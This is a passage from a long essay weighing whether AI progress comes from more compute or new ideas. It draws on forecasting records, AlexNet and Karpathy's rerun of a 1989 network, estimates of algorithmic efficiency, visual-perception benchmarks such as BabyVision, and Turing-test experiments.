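| Marcus on 2025, his "high confidence" predictions | Marcus | 16 | 0 | 1 |

Gwern was right that models would keep benefiting from writing out their reasoning, and that somebody would build a good music generator. He also expected at least one big surprise and suggested "Perhaps math?", because programs that prove theorems seemed close to a sudden improvement. His "most important wrong prediction" was that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT's success changed their minds within months. He also forecast that self-driving cars would make no major progress. He has not graded that forecast, but Waymo's expansion has largely contradicted it.

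Kokotajlo, another forecaster who expected rapid progress, wrote an imaginary history of 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) marks 7 of his 9 claims about 2022 as totally correct, but only 7 of his 16 about 2024. Believers in compute have also erred by being too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of the assumptions behind Ajeya Cotra's compute-based forecast held up, but that her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible.

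Brooks's ten successes should carry somewhat less weight than their number implies. Eight are forecasts that something would not happen before a certain year, and it still hasn't. A forecaster can always pass that sort of test by choosing a safe enough date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also marked four of the eight as correct before their dates had arrived. One of the four is that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of America's hundred largest cities before 2028. He counted services with remote staff, which made this forecast easier to disprove. He is very likely to be right, since Waymo was in 13 metropolitan areas in September.

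These forecasts are informative because well-informed people disagreed with them. Brooks collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The dates for eighteen have passed, and by his account none of those came true. Brooks himself was too optimistic about conversation. He expected that by 2025 people would have a talking assistant that remembered them over the long term. He blames the popularity of language models, which talk far better than he had expected but lack that kind of memory.

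Marcus predicted that in 2026 domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product". That looks about right, since a cleaning robot is on trial in San Francisco but no robot can reliably do the laundry. But this is weak evidence about whether the obstacle is a missing idea or a lack of data, because people who hold either view could have made the same prediction.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts in one survey of AI researchers with what happened. It found that the researchers, as a group, had predicted dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, mostly by a small margin.

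A missed forecast is weak evidence that a problem is deep when hardly anyone was working on it. Gwern expected a larger successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. He reports that Google ended that work when it merged its AI laboratories and set them to compete with ChatGPT, so nobody found out how well the successor would have done. Brooks says he was too optimistic about robots that help old people out of bed because he had expected governments and companies to pay for the basic research.

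The totals also don't show which side forecasts better, because the forecasters chose their own questions and mostly marked their own answers. For a fair comparison, they would need to give probabilities for the same events. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in ordinary use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. To test this fairly, he and the robot companies would need to agree now on a list of jobs like Holson's, a success rate, and whose kitchen to use.

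## Did past progress come from more compute or from new ideas?

Sutton and Brooks both argue from the history of AI, but they disagree about what caused its successes. If the main cause was more computing power, then adding more may be enough to give machines the abilities they still lack, but it may not be if each advance also needed a new idea. Researchers can partly test this by running old methods on new computers, or by giving an old method and a new one the same amount of compute.

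### What was new in AlexNet

Until 2012 most programs for naming the objects in photographs worked in two stages. They first calculated features that researchers had designed by hand, such as how many edges ran in each direction within a small patch. A fairly simple learning program then used those features to choose a label. The yearly ImageNet contest allowed five guesses from 1,000 categories for each test picture. The winners missed the right answer on 28% of pictures in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

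By 2012, hand-designed features had stopped improving much. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. The team had trained it on some extra photographs, but these explain little of the gap, because they got the error down to 16.4% using only the contest's own.

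Yet AlexNet's main ideas were old. Fukushima had proposed the convolutional design decades earlier. Backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how much each parameter contributed to an error, became widely known in 1986. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues combined the two in a network that recognised handwritten postcodes and took three days to train on a workstation.

AlexNet added some training tricks. Its units output zero for any negative input and passed positive inputs unchanged, which made a small test network learn about six times faster. Another trick, dropout, randomly switched off half the units in some layers at each training step, so the network could not rely too heavily on any one of them. Without dropout, the network memorised too much of its training data.

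By a rough count, AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, about seven million times the 6.4 × 10¹⁰ that LeCun's network took. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, AlexNet's training would have lasted some 60,000 years, but two gaming graphics cards did it in under a week. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already won image contests in 2011 by running convolutional networks on such cards, before anyone had published dropout, which suggests that the cards mattered more than dropout did. Krizhevsky's team expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

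### Rerunning a network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's postcode reader to see how much 33 years of new ideas would have improved it. The network had only 9,760 parameters, and LeCun's team had trained it on 7,291 small grey images of digits. The original images are lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection. His laptop finished training in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the original workstation. He then changed the method one step at a time, keeping each change as he added the next.

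| Version | Error on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| LeCun's result in 1989 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% |
| Modern way of scoring errors in training | 4.38% |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to a pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout and AlexNet's simpler units | 1.59% |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 training images and no other change | 2.74% |
| All the changes and 50,000 images | 1.25% |

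Better methods therefore removed about 60% of the mistakes without any new data. They needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken almost twelve days instead of three on LeCun's workstation. That would have been inconvenient but possible, so someone with the right ideas could have built a much better postcode reader on the computers of 1989.

How much credit the ideas deserve depends on the order in which the changes are made. Karpathy cut the number of misread digits from 82 to 24, a reduction of 58. If the better methods come first, they remove 50 mistakes and the extra data removes 8, so the methods account for 86% of the reduction. If the data comes first, it removes 28 and the methods remove 30, so the methods account for 52%. Any attempt to divide progress between ideas, data and compute has this difficulty, because the value of each depends on the others.

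Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He thought further large gains would need a bigger network, and therefore a faster computer. Reading digits is also much easier than naming the objects in a photograph, and nobody could have trained AlexNet on a 1989 workstation, even with an extra week of training.

### Does the design of the network matter?

Google's Vision Transformer had shown that a network trained on enough photographs could do without most of the convolutional design. In 2023, to test whether convolutional networks fell behind when they had similar resources, researchers at Google DeepMind trained some on about four billion photographs, with compute budgets comparable to those of Vision Transformers. The best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, in line with the published results for Vision Transformers.

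A plain network has even less built-in structure. Every input connects to every unit in the next layer, so the design doesn't distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones. Gregor Bachmann and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2023 that such networks improved greatly with more data and compute. After training on millions of photographs, the networks reached 95% on a test with tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, but only 58% on ImageNet, a harder test. The extra data and compute had made up for the missing structure only on the easier test.

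These results are good evidence for a modest version of the compute view, which holds that several designs work well enough and that the choice between them matters less as networks grow. In language, however, that choice has mattered more in larger networks.

### Measuring ideas by the compute they save

Researchers usually measure an improvement in method by how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10, that is a tenfold gain in efficiency. Researchers call such gains "algorithmic progress", and often treat a tenfold gain as equivalent to a computer ten times as large.

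That is simple enough if the saving is the same at every scale. But suppose the old method's error falls as C^(−a) and the new method's as C^(−b), where C is compute. Setting the two errors equal gives

saving = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

where C is now the compute used by the old method. If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving never changes. If a is 0.06 and b is 0.10, the exponent is 0.4, so every hundredfold increase in compute makes the saving about six times as large. The idea becomes more valuable without anybody improving it.

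For images, OpenAI researchers calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later found that better methods and more compute had contributed about equally to progress on ImageNet. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them also at Epoch AI, extended this work to text. They fitted a statistical model to data on more than 200 language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. From 2012 to 2023, that reduced the compute needed roughly 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about 10 million-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave a wide range for the efficiency gain, 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study.

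In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by experiment which ideas had saved so much compute. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the complete transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, they estimated a total saving of less than a factor of 100.

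The LSTM was the leading network for text before the transformer. It reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can directly use any earlier word in its input. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, LSTMs predicted words early in a passage about as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes and found that the gap widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. In a revised version from late 2026, they extend the curves to 2023 and account for a total 3,360-fold saving in compute.

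| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | The same saving in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 8.5 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings, and both save more as compute grows. The second came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them.

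Much of the steady yearly saving in the earlier estimate could therefore come from a couple of ideas that companies applied at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that adopts a current transformer, has no new ideas after that, and simply trains larger ones. Its methods will seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size.

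The exact multiple deserves little trust. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure comes from extending a fitted line across about five powers of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* extrapolated an earlier version of the results to 10²³ operations, somewhat beyond the 2023 level, and got a total multiple above 20,000. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap, though I would be surprised if they removed it.

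Ho has also revised his view. He now guesses that better software, including better data, cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. His 2024 method wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such rapid progress. At tenfold a year, the DeepSeek-V3 model, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are not very different.

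### The part played by data

Better training data may explain some of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The newest text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Researchers built the 2025 collection by training a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

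That sort of filtering is a new idea, but researchers can find it by trying many filters and keeping the best. It may also matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text as well as good text. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of that work stopped large training runs from breaking down, so its main benefit was to make it possible for developers to use more compute. A comparison between small models cannot measure that benefit.

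*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributes 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Advances shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.5, while the compute used to train the top model in the data grew nearly 5,000-fold. Ideas mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold.

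The 5,000-fold figure overstates growth at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues start from Meta's Llama 2, the best early model in their data, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the same period with roughly 25 times as much compute. Their data also ends just as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were becoming common. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have, though they cost more to run.

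### Why falling prices don't settle it

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

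Better ideas explain only part of this fall in prices. Developers learn to put the same ability into smaller models, but chips also get cheaper, and companies cut their profit margins or sell at a loss. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

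*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that the price of a given level of performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the influence of profit margins, it looked at openly available models, which many companies can compete to sell. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better methods.

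Estimates of progress also depend on which price is measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices across 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, they only halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce much more text for each answer. A buyer might see no saving in a year when Roodman and Bye record a 13-fold saving.

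### Could either have managed without the other?

Those who credit compute can argue that ideas come easily once researchers have the computing power to try them. In the three days that LeCun's workstation needed for one training run, Karpathy's laptop could have done it nearly 2,900 times. Faster hardware also influences which ideas researchers look for. Google's researchers designed the transformer in 2017 partly so that it could process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips. An LSTM has to process them in order, which leaves much of the chip idle.

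But small trials do not reliably produce good ideas. Gwern once hoped that automated search would find better network designs, but later concluded that it had wasted compute that should have gone into enlarging a standard model. Small trials can also mislead, because some improvements work only in small models and others only in large ones. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have achieved little, so a researcher who tried it might have abandoned a very good idea.

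At least for text, more compute can make up for lacking the right idea, but it takes years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, LSTMs would need about six years to make up a 3,360-fold disadvantage, and longer if the gap keeps widening. This estimate assumes that LSTMs would have kept improving along the fitted curve, and that engineers could have spread their training over enough chips. It also applies only to tasks for which developers already had a learning method and plenty of data. In image recognition, systems using hand-designed features had faster computers and over a million labelled photographs by 2012, but still did much worse than a neural network that learned its own features.

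The history therefore best supports a view between Sutton's and Brooks's. The main idea behind image recognition existed for more than twenty years before there was enough data and compute to make it work. More compute greatly improved language models, but it helped much more once they used the transformer. We can't tell from either case whether the abilities that machines still lack require more compute, as AlexNet's design did in 1989, or a new idea.

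AI systems that do research could eventually provide a more direct test, if they kept producing better methods while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether progress would then speed itself up. It did so in 49% of simulations overall, ranging from none of those with the slowest fifth of rates for algorithmic progress to 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that limits on that compute could stall progress.

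## Vision: do high scores on image tests show human-level sight?

A program can correctly label a photograph "mugs in a sink" and still be unable to tell which mug is in front, which one is clean, or how many there are. People see all this at a glance. The dispute about vision is whether a system that names and describes pictures well perceives them as people do, or has a different skill that produces the same test scores.

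Pictures are plentiful and the leading companies can afford to train on billions of them, so calling vision "hard" mostly means that an idea is missing. If ordinary new models close the gaps in machine vision, it was an engineering problem, but if similar gaps reappear with each new test, the method probably lacks something.

### How a language model takes in a picture

Most systems that answer questions about pictures are language models with an image encoder attached. The picture is cut into small squares, as in the Vision Transformer, and the encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that also reflects the squares around it. A small network then converts these lists into tokens, the format the language model uses for words. If each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. The model processes these in one sequence with the question,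 then predicts its answer one token at a time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts up to 256,000 tokens of mixed text, pictures and video.

Visual detail can get lost in the image encoder or in the language model. Developers often train the encoder to match pictures with their captions, which rarely mention details such as how many times two lines cross. The language model may fail to use details that the encoder kept. The encoder is usually much smaller than the language model. In Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in mid-2026, the encoder has 401 million parameters, while the whole model uses 104 billion for each token.

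### Where models outscore people

By 2015, three years after AlexNet, networks had overtaken people on ImageNet. A Microsoft network missed the right answer on only 3.6% of test pictures, while Karpathy, who labelled some of the pictures himself, missed about 5%. But roughly 120 of the 1,000 categories were dog breeds, so part of his difficulty was not knowing the breeds, which has little to do with eyesight.

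Newer tests combine recognition with reasoning. The table gives the best score among five leading models that Moonshot compared in July 2026, and the human scores that the tests' makers reported.

| Test | Best model | Best model using Python | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (competition problems with diagrams) | 95.8% | 98.6% | About 69% |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts in scientific papers) | 88.9% | 93.5% | 80.5% |
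| MMMU-Pro (university questions with pictures) | 83.0% | 86.5% | About 73 to 85%, depending on the expert |

These scores are weaker evidence about sight than they seem. Once a model has read the labels on a diagram, most of the remaining work is mathematics. Sometimes a model can answer a question without the picture. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a model could get 42.9% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, without any pictures, when random guessing would get roughly a quarter right. The model could work out some of the answers from the wording of the questions.

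### Puzzles for young children

A better test of sight uses questions that require almost no knowledge. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven such tasks, including whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, and which letter in a word is circled. The models averaged 58% and struggled most when shapes overlapped or were close together.

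The researchers then trained a very simple classifier on the encoder's output alone, and found that this output contained enough information to solve the tasks. The language model had failed to turn that information into correct answers. This gives the engineering view some support, since further training might teach a language model to use information it already receives.

*BabyVision*, published in January 2026, is a larger test of the same kind. Its 388 puzzles draw on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. The solver may have to follow a tangled line from an apple core to the right bin, count the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones, or find two identical shapes among many similar ones. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models, at 49.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus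 4.5 scored 14.2%. Adults counted the blocks correctly every time, but no model did so in more than 20.5% of attempts.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' errors to their reliance on words. A person fits a jigsaw piece by comparing outlines directly. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro described one piece as having a narrow "neck" and another as having a "shoulder", then compared these descriptions, which left out the exact curves. When following a line that crossed others, models often switched to the wrong line.

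Larger models did only a little better. In the Qwen3-VL family, the model with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6%, the one with 8 billion 13.1%, and the one with 235 billion 22.2%. The largest uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so compute grew less than these sizes imply. Chen and colleagues concluded that progress might require changes in design or training as well as more parameters.

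About six months later, Moonshot reported *BabyVision* scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. The gap between the best model and adults had apparently shrunk from 44 points to fewer than four.

But these newer models could write and run Python programs to enlarge part of a picture, measure a distance or compare two shapes pixel by pixel, whereas Chen and colleagues had only asked their models for an answer. On ZeroBench, a set of very difficult picture puzzles, using Python doubled the share that Fable 5 solved within five tries, from 23% to 46%. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles after Chen and colleagues published theirs.

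Dismissing a score because the model used tools would be unfair. People trace a tangled line with a finger, and nobody concludes that they can't see it. A program may be the right way to count a hundred identical shapes, but it is less helpful to a robot that needs to judge at once whether its hand will knock over the glass behind the mug.

### What newer tests found

In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported informal tests in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models of 2025 had failed to solve. Their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's, and the article suggested that superhuman performance might require more fundamental changes in design.

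*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) tests visual skills separately and finds that they are very uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so well on *BabyVision*, answered 10.7% of the counting questions correctly. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, got 27.5% of them right, and 66.7% of the questions about recognising things such as actions and colours. People also find it hard to count things in crowded pictures, so these figures alone don't show how far the models are behind. Still, it is odd that the newer model counts this badly when, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions that earlier models had failed in March.

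Models also scored well below the maximum on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic perception. In July, the highest score among the five models tested was 59.7%. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that, on this test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% for saying where things are, 62.4% for counting and 55.5% for judging depth.

Progress without Python has been quick in some areas. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* describes Chartography, a test of reading specialised graphics such as contour maps and the survival curves in medical papers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's newest model scored 73.4% on it without tools, up from 44.8% for the previous version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found the right place on a crowded computer screen in 92.7% of cases, against 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can sell these skills, so they have more reason to train for them than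 for counting blocks in a stack.

Understanding AI proposed using vision to test the assumption that data and compute will eventually produce general intelligence. It argued that general intelligence might be far away if new models improved dramatically at mathematics but only slightly at understanding images. The results since June weaken that argument, because vision has improved considerably too. But the results don't show how much of the improvement came from compute, since the companies also changed how they trained the models between versions.

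### Do models make people's mistakes?

A model could match a person's score by a very different method, and its mistakes can help reveal that method. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People choose the shape about 95% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified the pictures by texture in 70 to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Many researchers took this to mean that networks, unlike people, recognise surfaces rather than objects.

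Later studies found problems with the pictures themselves. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people identified the shapes and textures in them. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may therefore have answered "cat" because they could barely make out the elephant skin. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing texture from the background alone changed the networks' scores, which should hardly happen if the scores measured how well the networks represent shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion, based on experiments that suppressed one kind of visual information at a time.

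A change in training can make networks respond to the test pictures much as people do, whatever those pictures measure. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitated the way a child's eyesight matures by starting with blurred, low-contrast pictures and gradually sharpening them. A ResNet-50 trained this way on at most 1.5 million pictures chose shapes nearly as often as people do, and more often than any other model in the comparison, including large vision-language models. This supports the view that a better idea can do what extra scale has not, though the evidence comes from a test with known faults.

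Error consistency is a broader measure. It compares whether a person and a model get the same pictures right and wrong, after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each identify 80% of a set of distorted pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5.

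The measure becomes less useful as models improve, because a low κ may mean only that the model is more accurate than the person. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models now outperform people on some kinds of distorted pictures, and that the highest possible κ depends on the gap between their accuracies. If the person gets 80% right and the model gets 99% right, κ can't exceed about 0.08, even if the person also misses every picture that the model misses.

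Some of the difference does seem to come from how models process pictures. *Low-Pass Filtering* reports that models behave more like people when a filter removes the finest detail from their input. This suggests that the models rely on detail that people ignore or can't see. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a similar difference between models and people in grouping, such as seeing a line of separate dots as a single row. Such differences needn't make a model worse at its job, but they make its failures harder for people to anticipate.

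### Pictures altered to cause errors

An adversarial image is one altered so slightly that people barely notice, but in a way that may make a network misread it completely. To make one, an attacker uses the same calculation as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters and increases the error instead of reducing it. In 2014, researchers at Google altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person. A network that had correctly labelled the original labelled the altered version a gibbon, with more than 99% confidence.

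The best-known defence is to include altered pictures in the training data. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues worked out scaling laws for this defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Ordinary networks label almost all of them correctly. Under a standard attack, their best network labelled 74% correctly. They predicted that accuracy would rise slowly with scale and level off near 90%, and they considered it impractical to reach that level by scaling alone.

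The estimate for people is also only about 90%, because some attacks change a tiny picture so much that it no longer shows the original object. The best network still scores about 16 points below that, on one of the easiest image collections in the field. The curve here implies that an affordable solution needs a better method.

### Physics in generated video

A video generator has to get the movement of objects right to continue a film correctly, so its films are evidence about what it has learned of the physical world. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. The researchers gave it a picture and an instruction, then looked for the solution in the eight-second video it produced. With ten tries at each maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the five-by-five mazes, while Veo 2, announced about six months earlier,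 solved 14%. Veo 3 failed at other tasks, including generating a video of robot arms folding a T-shirt.

The system also included a language model that rewrote the instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably solved some of the tasks. They found that a separate language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video model probably contributed something there. But when Chen and colleagues had image generators draw their answers to 280 *BabyVision* puzzles, the best got 18.3% right, and none of the three traced a single maze correctly.

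Realistic video can also get the physics wrong. In early 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, such as objects falling and colliding, and had video generators continue the films from their opening moments. They scored how closely each continuation matched the real film, with 100% set as the agreement between two real films of the same event. The best generator scored just under 30%. OpenAI's Sora, whose videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, scored 10%. Those generators are now old, but the result is a good reason not to judge the physics of newer ones by how realistic their videos look.

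A 2024 experiment at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, comes closer to showing which view is right. Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated balls that moved and collided according to exact laws. More data and larger models steadily reduced the error for balls moving at speeds within the training range, but barely helped for slower or faster balls, where the error stayed much higher. The models had apparently learned to imitate similar examples instead of learning the laws. They did better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers trained them on a wider variety of combinations, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%.

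Most everyday scenes are new arrangements of familiar things, so people who expect scale to be enough can cite the results on new combinations. Those who think an idea is missing can cite the failures at higher speeds, because anyone who had grasped the law would handle a faster ball. LeCun's proposal to predict summaries instead of pixels may be part of the answer. In 2025 Meta's researchers showed models pairs of videos, one of which contained something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. In one standard test, a model trained in LeCun's way made larger prediction errors on the impossible video in 98% of the pairs, while models that predicted pixels were close to chance. But on a harder test that Meta released a few months later, even the best models did little better than guessing, though people found it easy.

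### What each view predicts next

If compute and ordinary engineering are enough, models should soon match adults on *BabyVision* without using Python, and their first scores on each new test of basic sight should be higher than on the one before. Recent results give this view considerable support. Models closed most of the gap with adults on *BabyVision* in half a year, and GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*.

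If machine vision still needs a new idea, models should keep failing on unfamiliar material and on images with small alterations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9% on *BabyVision* but 10.7% on counting, which looks like an example, although the tests differ in difficulty and in the tools they allow. A fairer test would give models and six-year-olds the same new puzzles, which no developer has seen, with a short time limit and no programming tools. If a model matched the children on several such sets in a row, there would be little reason to say that it lacked basic sight.

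People who blame unreliability would expect a model to pass that trial and still be unready for many jobs. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* describes 67 tasks built from real photographs, including counting objects and finding defects. Fable 5, which Anthropic had called the best model for vision, completed 50 of them and came tenth. With so few tasks, chance could shift its score by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking doesn't mean much. For a factory, the 17 failures matter more than the ranking. An inspection system that checks 10,000 parts a day and is right 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day that somebody has to find.

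## Language: does it count if the machine needs far more data than a child?

Language models now write and converse in the world's major languages about as well as an ordinary adult. Many AI researchers wanted a machine that could follow a conversation, translate a letter, or work out what "it" means in "put it back where it was", and by that standard most of the problem looks solved. But linguists usually asked how a child becomes fluent after hearing a few tens of millions of words. A language model trains on hundreds of thousands of times as many, so its fluency may not answer their question.

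If the goal is to build machines that use language, the remaining difficulties are mainly a lack of data and a lack of reliability. Explaining how children learn language from so little experience may be hard because an idea is missing.

### Passing for a person

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe an experiment whose first results they released in 2025. Interrogators exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and paid online volunteers, took turns as interrogators and as the people being questioned, and played 1,023 games.

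The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. At 50%, they would be doing no better than guessing.

| Machine | Told to adopt a persona | Given only basic instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |

The persona was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With it, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. Nobody had coached those people to seem human, so the comparison was slightly unfair to them. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama usually lost.

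Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of the time with the same persona. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Somebody had to tell the models what kind of person to imitate, which suggests they lacked some understanding of how people come across. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying models may be less good at working out what it takes to seem human. A newer model has since managed this step. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the rules of a similar game and had it write its own role instructions. They expected Finns to catch the model because the game was in Finnish, which has much less text online than English and differs a good deal between speech and writing. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right,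 16 wrong and 3 too uncertain to count. With so few games, judges who could spot the model two thirds of the time might still have produced this result.

The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on slang and relaxed grammar, which they took as signs of a person. The American interrogators mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Both experiments therefore measure how well a model matches people's idea of a person, a narrower test than Turing intended.

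Models also leave traces that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, saw pairs of conversations and picked out the one between two people 78% of the time.

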